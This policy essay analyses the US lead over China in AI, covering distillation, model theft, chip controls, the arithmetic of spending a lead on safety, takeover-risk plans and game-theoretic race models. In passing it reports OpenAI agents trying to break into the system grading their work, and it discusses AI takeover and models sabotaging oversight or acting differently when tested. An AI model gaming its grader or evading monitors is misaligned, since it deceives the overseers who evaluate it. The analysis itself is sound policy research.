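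Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader released an equally good one. If the leader had held its model for four months before release and the follower held its own for two weeks, the follower finished seven and a half months after the leader. The gap between the release dates would be about half the gap between the completion dates.

Testers can also underestimate a rival's capabilities. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, observes that Chinese companies seem to be moving from open release to keeping their best models proprietary. A military project might never release anything. Safeguards can also mislead testers, because a model that refuses to write an attack looks unable to write one. UK AISI / CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards for this reason.

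IFP warns that automated research may widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. Rivals would then know less about the leader's position just as it mattered more, and the leader's own government might not know much either unless the company told it.

### How rivals catch up

A leader can do least about independent discovery. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Rivals then knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later. Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes R1 as a very quick change of direction by a Chinese company, and Kimi K3 as good execution of methods that the field already knew. A leader can still try to limit the chips that rivals have for testing their ideas.

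Published research spreads ideas more directly. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Qi points out that American companies have also absorbed published Chinese techniques for making models cheaper to run. Companies can publish less, but outside researchers would then find it harder to check their safety work. China also produces 23.2 percent of the world's AI publications, according to The Next Web, so American secrecy would stop only some ideas from spreading.

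Employees who change jobs take their knowledge of methods with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Companies can let fewer people see the most valuable methods, though this slows their research. Governments have more influence over movement between countries, and The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 percent. This drop may hurt the American lead more than departures do, because the United States has relied heavily on researchers from abroad. It's hard to say how many months either effect takes off a lead.

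The numbers for distillation are firmer. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that groups linked to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to pass for ordinary heavy use. In September it disclosed a larger campaign. Qi recounts both cases and notes that they rest on Anthropic's own investigation and that nobody can yet say how much the copying improved the Chinese models.

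Rivals often gain most from copying the record of how a strong model works through a long task, including its mistakes and corrections, rather than its final answer. A stronger leading model therefore gives them better material to learn from. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and it says K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. Claude's safeguards may have left few examples of hacking to copy, but K3 might also have been weaker because the tasks were hard.

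To limit distillation, companies can close suspicious accounts and hide more of a model's reasoning. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that this kind of distillation is illegal and to make it easier for companies to share warnings. But a company that sells access to its models can't completely prevent distillation, because customers have to see the answers.

Stealing a model's files would be the fastest way to close a gap. The files fit on a few hard drives, and whoever has them can run the model without repeating any of the research. In 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the files spread across the internet about a week later. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A foreign intelligence service that stole a leading model would have good reason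 to keep the theft secret, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that models are secure.

IFP recommends that the government agree on security guidelines for model files and test them in its own facility. A rival that stole a model would still need chips to run it and skilled researchers to improve it, so the theft might let the rival match the leader for only one generation of models.

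The United States has more control over chips than over other parts of AI development, but its restrictions do not fully keep China from using them. Anthropic cites a federal case against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet from another country. According to Qi, Washington has since tightened access to computing power abroad.

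China can't easily replace these chips with its own. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The shortage may also matter more than it used to, because training AI agents requires computing power for them to attempt long tasks repeatedly. Clever design can reduce the computing power needed for a model's initial training, but agents still need these repeated attempts.

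If the United States closed some of these channels, cutting off the flow of ideas from the leader would immediately lengthen the time the follower needed to catch up. The published lag might not change much at first, because the follower's current models would be as good as before. The effect would appear in comparisons only when the follower released new models.

### Could the lead grow to two years?

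In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so they would have to enforce chip controls more strictly, stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, and obstruct distillation. Like CNAS, Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to compound. It also thinks a large lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

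The essay gives no calculation for its range of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and it would gain customers if those models fell behind and if the government promoted American AI abroad, which the essay supports. But some of the evidence comes from sources without that interest. CAISI independently found an eight-month lag, and executives at Chinese AI companies have complained about the shortage of chips.

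Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the essay in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, objecting first to its deadline. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the company now expects it by 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that such systems were two years away. If AI takes ten years or more to change national power, he argues, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, because China would have time to build its own chip industry and supply chains that the United States could not restrict.

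Ding's second objection is to Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new AI capability into military use in weeks. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than through new weapons. He finds similar friction in an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand but, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by the AI.

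Ding also doubts that China would put equally good models to better use, since its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. Slower adoption would also lengthen the American lead in practice, though Ding does not draw this out. If the lead is seven months and China needs a year longer than the United States to put a new capability to work, the United States would be using it 19 months before China, even without new controls.

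Ding is persuasive about deadlines, factories and armies, but his historical cases are a weaker guide to software because none of those technologies helped design its own next version. He mentions only briefly that AI might differ if it comes to improve itself, and progress since he wrote makes that possibility harder to dismiss. He focuses mostly on how much a lead of 12 to 24 months in models would be worth, and leaves open whether a lead could get that long.

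By late 2026 the evidence on that point was mixed. Washington and the American companies had tightened some of the controls Anthropic wanted, and China had dropped out of the top ten on Artificial Analysis's index. But Raschka's estimate of 93 days is far less than a year, and even the nine months in Ahmed's warning would be below Anthropic's range.

### Why faster progress cuts both ways

When AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. IFP describes this horizon as doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. A leader three months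 ahead can handle tasks about 35 percent longer than the follower can at the slower rate, and about 80 percent longer at the faster rate.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Three months of progress therefore equals 3.5 points at the faster rate and 1.5 points at the slower one.

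AI's contribution to research could widen the gap further. Qi describes a METR study from November that estimated Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier speed, probably because of its own use of AI. At that speed, a three-month lead is worth nearly six months of progress at the old rate. Qi worries that American companies are limiting what rivals can learn from their models while learning more from those models themselves. But Qi finds too little evidence to conclude that a lasting difference in speed has appeared.

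A larger technological gap gives the leader more to use or offer, but no more time to do so. Governments still have to consult allies, draft terms and train inspectors, and AI has so far done little to speed this up. The United Nations commission took six months just to vote on the Baruch Plan, so a leader three months ahead would have lost its lead halfway through those talks.

Fast progress also makes errors in estimating the lead more serious. Overestimating it by two months matters little if AI barely changes in that time, but if a new generation of models arrives, a government may find that it has been negotiating on the basis of a lead it no longer has.

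### The bomb, the battleship and AI

HMS *Dreadnought* is a third case, in which rivals could see Britain's lead and responded within a few years. Britain commissioned the battleship in December 1906, little more than a year after starting work on it. It carried ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany spent about a year revising its designs and commissioned its first comparable ship, *Nassau*, in October 1909.

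The new ship made all existing battleships look outdated, including Britain's own, which far outnumbered Germany's. This gave Germany a chance to compete in a new class of ship in which Britain had only a small lead. But Britain could not have kept its old advantage by waiting. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had published a proposal for a similar ship in 1903, and the United States and Japan were already working on their own designs.

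Britain stayed ahead because it had more shipyards and more money for ships, and it still had the larger fleet of dreadnoughts when war came in 1914. Its leaders still felt insecure. Admiral John Fisher, the dreadnought's main champion, suggested to King Edward VII that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. In 1909 Britain ordered eight new ships because it feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced. Germany turned out to have built far fewer than the British government had feared.

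| | Atomic bomb | HMS *Dreadnought* | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of the lead | About four years | Just under three years over Germany | About three to eight months over China; less between companies |
| Visibility | Rivals can detect a test but may miss a secret programme | Ships are visible in the yards, and parliaments vote the money | Anyone can test released models; outsiders can't see unreleased ones |
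| Ease of copying | Hard: needs uranium and huge plants, though spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two | The idea is public, but ships need yards, guns and armour | Ideas spread in months, and a thief could copy a finished model in hours; chips are hard to replace |
| Who holds the lead | One government | One government | A few competing companies |
| Conversion time | About four years to build an arsenal that matched the war plans | Short for one ship, years for a fleet | Very short for hacking, probably years for weapons and industry |
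| Does the leader know how far ahead it is? | No: the last forecasts were almost four years too long | Fairly well, apart from scares such as that of 1909 | Only roughly, and estimates can change within a week |

American analysts overestimated their country's nuclear lead because they believed the Soviet Union was short of uranium. A forecast of China's progress in AI based on its legal supply of chips could fail in the same way, since smuggled and rented chips are hard to count. Analysts should check such forecasts against the models that Chinese companies produce.

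The battleship case suggests that a leader that introduces a better method may wipe out part of its own earlier advantage, because everyone then starts again from nearly the same point. DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's reasoning models looks like a similar case. In both the nuclear and battleship cases, the leader's capacity to produce lasted longer than its technical lead. The United States kept far more bombs than the Soviet Union after 1949, and Britain kept more dreadnoughts than its rivals. The American advantage in chips could likewise outlast the American advantage in models.

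Unlike an atomic bomb or a battleship, a better AI model can help build its successor, so a lead in AI might widen by itself. It could also disappear faster, because one successful theft could give a follower the leader's best model, whereas no spy could have stolen the American nuclear stockpile or the British fleet. American aircraft found traces of the first Soviet atomic test within a week, but the victim of a model theft might believe for months that it was still ahead.

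The American government also has less direct control over AI than it had over the bomb. In 1946 Truman could offer to give up every American bomb because his government owned them all. A president who offered to slow American AI today would be making that offer on behalf of several companies, none of which could safely stop unless the others did.

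## How much time for safety a lead can buy

If the leading American companies slowed down together, the time they gained would depend on how far ahead they were, how much they slowed, and how quickly Chinese companies kept advancing. A six-month lead can give them anything from six months to several years.

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, counted in months of its own progress at full speed. It slows to a fraction s of full speed, while the follower advances at a fraction v of that same speed. If v is larger than s, the lead shrinks by v - s each month, and the follower draws level after L/(v - s) months. The leader also makes some progress in that time, which would have taken it s × L/(v - s) months at full speed. The rest is the delay it has gained:

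delay = L(1 - s)/(v - s)

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the follower moves as fast as the leader does at full speed (v = 1). The leader can then delay its own progress by six months before the follower catches up, however it slows down. If it stops completely, the follower catches up in six months. If it goes at half speed, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, but the leader makes six months of progress in that time, so the delay is still six months. Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead fits this case.

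The result changes if the follower's research is slower than the leader's. Parrack estimates that a leading American company's research is 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's, which would make v 1/1.9, or about 0.53.

| Leader's speed (s) | Follower draws level, v = 1 | Delay, v = 1 | Follower draws level, v = 1/1.9 | Delay, v = 1/1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 6 months | 6 months | 11.4 months | 11.4 months |
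| 0.25 | 8 months | 6 months | 21.7 months | 16.3 months |
| 0.4 | 10 months | 6 months | 47.5 months | 28.5 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 6 months | 228 months | 114 months |

The lead never shrinks if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower. A leader that exactly matched the speed of a follower with v = 1/1.9 would gain 5.7 months of delay every year and stay six months ahead.

The large delays in the table take a long time to build up. At s = 0.4, the leader gains its 28.5 months over almost four years, while making 19 months of progress. If the leader is less than 19 months of progress from the safety threshold (the level of capability that present safety knowledge and institutions can handle), it can't get the full delay. Suppose the threshold is D months of full-speed progress away. The follower gets there after (L + D)/v months, so the leader can delay the crossing by at most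 (L + D)/v - D. With a six-month lead and v = 1/1.9, this is 11.4 months if the leader is already at the threshold, 16.8 months if the threshold is six months away, and 22.2 months if it is a year away.

The large delays are also sensitive to v. If v turns out to be 0.6 instead of 0.53, the delay at s = 0.4 falls from 28.5 months to 18.

The follower's speed also depends on the leader's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore divide Chinese capabilities into a part that comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and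 the use of American models in research. They focus particularly on distillation because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to curb.

Suppose the follower's own research gives it a fraction h of the leader's full speed, and the rest of its progress rises and falls with the leader's speed s, so that the follower's speed is v = h + (1 - h)s. A lead of L then buys a delay of L/h, however much the leader slows. If 40 percent of the follower's progress comes from its own research, a six-month lead buys 15 months. In practice, the follower would slow down later than the leader, because it could keep copying what the leader had already built. In Gan's scenario, a six-month lag takes 12 months to close after the leader stops completely, which implies an average v of 0.5.

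### Can the United States afford to slow down?

In a paper published in October by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack accepts the safety case for pacing AI research and examines how pacing would affect American security. He assumes that companies would keep selling and using AI while they paced their research, for example by capping the number of chips they use for it. He concludes that the United States can do this without undue risk to its security because its real advantage is a compute lead of about nine to one, which he estimates is worth several years, rather than its research lead of a few months.

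He first argues that pacing might slow a company very little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace could match a sprint if it avoided such setbacks. A company that loses two months a year to accidents is running at 83 percent of full speed, so pacing at 80 percent would barely slow it. But the evidence comes mostly from one company in one bad summer, and other companies may sprint with fewer accidents.

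Parrack argues mainly that a compute lead becomes a lead in research speed as AI takes over more of the research. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the speed, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American company with that advantage could match its Chinese counterpart's speed using less than a third of its own research chips. If it used twice its counterpart's compute, it would be about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would keep growing while it used the remaining chips for safety and security.

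*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of this kind. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, an independent auditor would check the figures, and work that makes AI more capable could use only a limited share of compute. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on such work. A 15 percent cap would cut that to less than a quarter of its former level. By the square-root rule, research would continue at about half speed, close to Parrack's figure for a Chinese competitor. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

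Parrack also argues that if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could use its extra copies to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the United States only matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China (8.5 against 0.5). Extra copies protect a country whose models are near parity, but they help much less if its models are clearly worse. In the tests on Chrome flaws, for example, nine times as many copies of Kimi K3 would probably still have achieved less than a few copies of a better model.

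Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. One is that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, and that China has enough chips to match training runs of about 100,000 chips and possibly much larger ones. Suppose the United States has nine times as many chips as China, and the leading American company owns a quarter of them. That company would have 2.25 times China's entire stock. If China pooled all its chips, the company's speed advantage would drop from 1.9 to about 1.5. With a six-month lead, a full stop would then give nine months for safety instead of 11.4, and slowing to s = 0.4 would give 14 months instead of 28.5. That loss would be serious, but to cause it China would have to take every chip away from its businesses and armed forces.

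Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American compute lead at seven to one in November 2026, with American models six to nine months ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had earlier put the compute lead at ten to one. This difference matters little, since a full stop would still allow a delay of about ten months if the gap between leading companies narrowed in proportion. But if controls failed so badly that Chinese companies had as many chips as American ones, the delay would shrink to the six-month lead itself. A four-year slowdown would also give China four years to build or smuggle chips, so the last months of a long delay are the least certain.

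Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident, because estimates of the lead can change in a week. A compute lead makes this mistake easier to fix. A leader that returned to full speed would gain almost half a month on the follower every month, and could make up a one-month deficit in a little over two months. But Parrack's estimate of 1.9 assumes that both sides have equally capable models. A follower that pulled ahead would have better AI systems doing its research, so it might progress faster than the estimate implies.

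His argument is therefore more convincing for a moderate slowdown, in which American companies move as fast as their Chinese rivals or slightly faster, than for a long stop. It also requires all the American companies to slow down. If only one does, and an equally fast American competitor is a month behind, the company that slows gains only a month for safety work.

### How much time would safety work need?

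Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long it would take to make very capable AI safe. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, starts from how much time each level of political support might provide. He uses "takeover" to mean misaligned AI systems seizing control from people. The table combines his plans with his probabilities, as charbel raphael sets them out on the Alignment Forum.

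| Plan | Who supports safety work | Time available | Chance of this situation | Chance of takeover in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none, and limited compute | 45% | 45% |
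| E | Almost nobody | None | 15% | 75% |

A six-month lead over an equally fast follower would give the leader enough time for Plan C. Against a follower moving at half the leader's speed, the same lead would provide an amount of time well into Plan B's range. The leader could not get ten years unless it could keep pace with the follower while moving at a safe speed, or the follower agreed to slow down too.

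In Greenblatt's estimates, a few months make a large difference. The risk of takeover falls by 25 percentage points between Plan D and Plan C, but only by 6 points between Plan B and Plan A, although Plan A has at least seven more years. Part of the drop from Plan D to Plan C must come from who is in charge, because a company that would use its lead for safety would probably be more careful in other ways. Plan D accounts for more than half of the overall risk of 38 percent, and Greenblatt thinks people should mainly work on improving outcomes under Plans C and D. The figures are one researcher's judgement from October 2025, and they can't be used to work out how much an additional month would reduce the risk.

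Amodei's "extra year or two" falls in the range of Plan B. He worries that within six to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of AI agents as badly misaligned as those in the summer's incidents, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the safety threshold is six to 12 months of full-speed progress away, and American companies have a six-month lead over Chinese companies that progress 1/1.9 times as fast (v = 1/1.9), the American companies could gain between 17 and 22 months by slowing together. If Chinese companies are equally fast, the American companies could gain only six months. Amodei hopes to gain the time through coordination, first among companies in democracies and later between governments.

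Amodei also explains why he rejected a slowdown in 2023 and supports one now. In 2023, he objected that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or cheating, so trying to make future systems safe by studying them was, he writes, like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can study how it happens. For example, in the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the system grading their work.

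Researchers could use such cases to find out which parts of a model's training led to the behaviour, change them, and see whether the behaviour stops. They also need to check whether a model behaves equally well when it doesn't realise it is being tested, and to build monitors that catch it when it misbehaves. This work needs frontier models because a weaker model may never attempt the deception that researchers want to prevent, and a fix that works on a weaker model may fail on one clever enough to notice the test. The strongest models can also do much of the research themselves, though people then have to check that a misaligned model has not sabotaged it.

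Other work can start with existing models and institutions. Companies can protect their files against foreign spies, record what their agents do, and give outside evaluators access. Parrack thinks companies would need government help to withstand a determined state. Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how society should use AI, and better models won't make a legislature deliberate much faster.

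### Is a short lead worth spending?

A cautious leader seems to have little reason to stop if its lead is shorter than the safety work it has to cover. Suppose the work takes exactly 24 months and is useless until it is finished. A leader that can gain only six months for this work would give up its position for nothing, perhaps to a follower that takes less care.

But the leader doesn't know how much time the work will take. If it thinks any length from zero to 24 months is equally likely, a six-month delay gives it a 25 percent chance of finishing, and an 11.4-month delay gives it almost 50 percent. Unfinished work can also help. A monitor that catches half of an AI system's attempts at sabotage is much better than none, and a leader may learn within weeks that a planned training method is dangerous.

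The leader has to weigh this benefit against the danger of misjudging its lead and being overtaken. Suppose the risk of disaster is 40 percent if the leader races on, 30 percent if it uses its lead for safety and still finishes first, and 60 percent if a careless follower finishes first. Using the lead for safety then reduces the overall risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below one in three. If the follower is as careful as a racing leader, its risk is also 40 percent, and using the lead for safety reduces the overall risk even when the leader will probably be overtaken. The case for using a short lead this way is therefore weakest when the estimate of its length is poor and the rival is reckless.

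Work done in advance makes a short lead more useful. If a safety programme needs 24 months and researchers can finish 15 months of the work before the company reaches the threshold, the remaining nine months fit within a delay of 11.4 months. The company can also put more effort into each month by shifting chips away from capabilities. In Larsen and Dean's example, this raises the share of compute for research that doesn't make AI more capable from 4 to 11 percent, which nearly triples the compute behind each month of that research. Some tasks can't be sped up this way, because each experiment depends on the result of the last.

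In the simple arithmetic, a leader gains exactly as much time by racing now and stopping at the threshold as by slowing down at once. Take a leader with a six-month lead, a threshold 12 months away and v = 1/1.9. If it races for a year, its lead grows to 11.7 months, and it can then stop for 22.2 months before the follower catches up. If it instead slows to 35 percent of full speed today, it reaches the threshold together with the follower, 22.2 months later than it would have at full speed.

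Safety research would probably be more productive in the late months, since researchers would have stronger models to study and to help them. This is the best argument for racing first, and it fits the claim in Aschenbrenner's *the free world must prevail* that every month of lead will matter for safety. But a leader that races could lose its larger lead to theft just before needing it, while slowing early leaves the follower less to copy. A leader that races also has to recognise the threshold when it gets there. It would then have to stop when its models are most valuable and its investors expect the most, and there is little reason to think a government or company that won't slow down today would do so then.

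### How much of its lead will a leader choose to spend?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) is an early formal account of why a leader would neglect safety when its rivals are close. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

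Teams also differ from a single cautious planner because they dislike losing. The model calls this enmity, e. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that e = 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the winner's safety depends on e and on the gap g between the two most skilled teams:

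winner's safety = g/e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader chooses safety S. The second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below S - g. Winning would then be worth about S - g to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth (1 - e)S, because the leader avoids disaster with probability S and the second team gets 1 - e when it does. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if S - g is at most (1 - e)S, or equivalently if S is at most g/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition.

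With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. If the gap doubled to 0.4, the leader could choose complete safety. With the original gap, it could do the same if enmity fell to 0.2. If enmity instead rose to 1, so that a rival's victory seemed as bad as a disaster, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2.

The risk of disaster also depends on how much skill matters. In the model, each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety. With two teams and enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 83 percent if µ is 0.5 and 30 percent if µ is 3. More competitors increase the risk, because the top two are then usually closer in skill. With µ at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster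 from 83 to 92 percent.

Information about rivals can also increase the danger. In a race between two teams with enmity of 1 and µ of 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows its own skill or its rival's. If both teams know both skill levels, the average chance of disaster is 42 percent. A team that knows neither has to act as if its opponent is average, and taking a little more risk rarely changes the result, but a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. Public tests that show several AI companies within three points of each other could put the same pressure on them. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement.

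On this account, the American lead over China does little to make American companies careful, because their caution depends on the gap to their nearest competitor. The model does not include a government that could impose a common pace on them. It also treats the race as a single decision in which each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit, whereas some real precautions, such as better security, may barely slow a company down or may even protect its lead.

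The model is too optimistic about leaders in other ways. It assumes that a team knows how dangerous its choices are, and that it cares only about finishing first, not how far ahead it finishes. A real company earns more if its product is much better than the next one, so it may keep racing even when its lead is large enough to slow down. It may also underestimate the danger, or believe that its competitors are so careless that it has a duty to stay as far ahead as possible.

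A leader with a small gap could still choose more safety if losing became less painful. Bova and colleagues add a clause to the model that requires the winner to give away part of any extremely large profits. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, if the winner has to donate half the prize to causes that both teams value as much as their own profits, effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader chooses complete safety. The companies would have to sign in advance and believe that the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues note that a company with such a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

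## When two rivals can hold each other to a safe pace

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team decides only once how careful to be. Real rivals can watch each other and change speed, so a company can slow down and then speed up again if its competitor doesn't follow. This way, two companies can sometimes keep each other to a safe pace without a contract or a government. Whether this works depends on how dangerous the race is, how much each would gain by getting ahead, and how soon each would notice the other speeding up.

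### How danger can make restraint stable

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk grows with the firm's distance from the threshold. The firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would permanently end for both.

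A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Suppose the firms are level and at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α - β. If both pace, they move at speed g and their profits grow at g(α - β), but they face no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 - g)(α - β) to profit growth, and the firms do better to pace if the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, exceeds this amount. Since the hazard rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value to the firms as the rising one.

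If a firm's rival will never slow down, the firm can reduce the risk by slowing alone only if it is the leader, because the risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone. If the leader slows to speed g, its own progress adds gα to its profit growth instead of α, and the follower's progress subtracts β either way. The leader gains from slowing alone, at least briefly, only if the effective hazard is above (1 - g)α.

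| Effective hazard | Range when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 - g)(α - β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From (1 - g)(α - β) to (1 - g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 - g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

"Stable" here means that neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are stable. With their discount rate of 3, pacing forever is worth 0.4 times a firm's current profit, and racing forever is worth 0.345 times. Both firms would therefore rather pace, but if they are already racing, neither gains by slowing first.

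If two firms are already keeping to a safe pace, the threat of a race can hold them to it. Each firm keeps to the pace as long as the other always has, and races forever once either breaks it. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. A firm that breaks the pace starts a race that leaves it worse off, unlike the follower in the commitment problem, which gains by breaking its promise once it has caught up.

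The range in which both outcomes are stable is (1 - g)β wide. If a rival's progress did no harm, β would be zero, the range would vanish, and each firm could choose its pace without considering the other's. The more a firm loses when its rival advances, the more the result depends on what each expects the other to do.

Patience helps the firms keep to a safe pace here, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater danger later in a race. In Powell's model, patience could instead break the peace. Faster safety progress also helps. If the hazard above the threshold were always 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the two cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing would no longer be stable.

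### When the leader should wait

Pacing requires a firm that is ahead to let the other catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races until it draws level. The leader races until it is a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the safety threshold, then waits for either safety or the follower to catch up. It may gain by going a little further before it waits, because it keeps its whole lead while it races and loses it while it waits. Once the firms are level, they pause until safety has caught up and then move at speed g.

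Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is exactly at the threshold, at 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. The leader slows to half speed, and the follower closes the gap in 0.2 units of time. What the slowdown is worth to the leader depends on what the follower does next:

| Leader's choice | What happens after the firms draw level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | They never draw level | 0.3448 |
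| Slow down | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Slow down | Both pace | About 0.370 |

Fudenberg and Koh report the first two values, and the third follows from the same arithmetic. The leader loses 1.5 percent by slowing if its rival always races, and gains about 7 percent if its rival will pace after catching up. A leader can therefore risk slowing first when its lead is small, if it has good reason to expect the follower to stop racing once it catches up.

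A large lead makes waiting less attractive. With the same numbers, if the follower is more than about 0.29 behind, the leader does better to race forever than to start waiting at the threshold. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, a leader with a larger gap takes more care, because it can be careful and still finish first. Fudenberg and Koh's leader has to give up its whole lead before the two firms can pace together, which takes a long time when the gap is large. The follower therefore has a reason to keep racing, since slowing down would widen the gap and make the leader less willing to wait.

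Firms can also start pacing too late. If the leader is already far above the safety threshold, both it and an equally advanced rival would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up. Their existing systems would remain dangerous during a long pause, so they would give up growth and still risk disaster. An agreement to pace is easier to sustain if it begins before the firms' systems are far above the threshold.

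### Progress that a rival cannot see

So far each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time, L, before the firm releases it. A firm that stops pacing can race for that long before its rival notices, gaining an extra lead of (1 - g)L. The rival then starts racing too, but both firms have the same top speed, so it never makes up the lost ground.

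However long a firm takes to notice that its rival has broken the pace, firms will not pace if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can pace if it is above the upper cutoff. In the middle range, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable only up to a critical lag. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same. Pacing is then worth 0.4, while breaking the pace is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never notices. The two are worth the same at the critical lag, which is about 0.61 units of time. The critical lag falls to 0.20 if the hazard is 0.7, and to 0.09 if it is 0.6.

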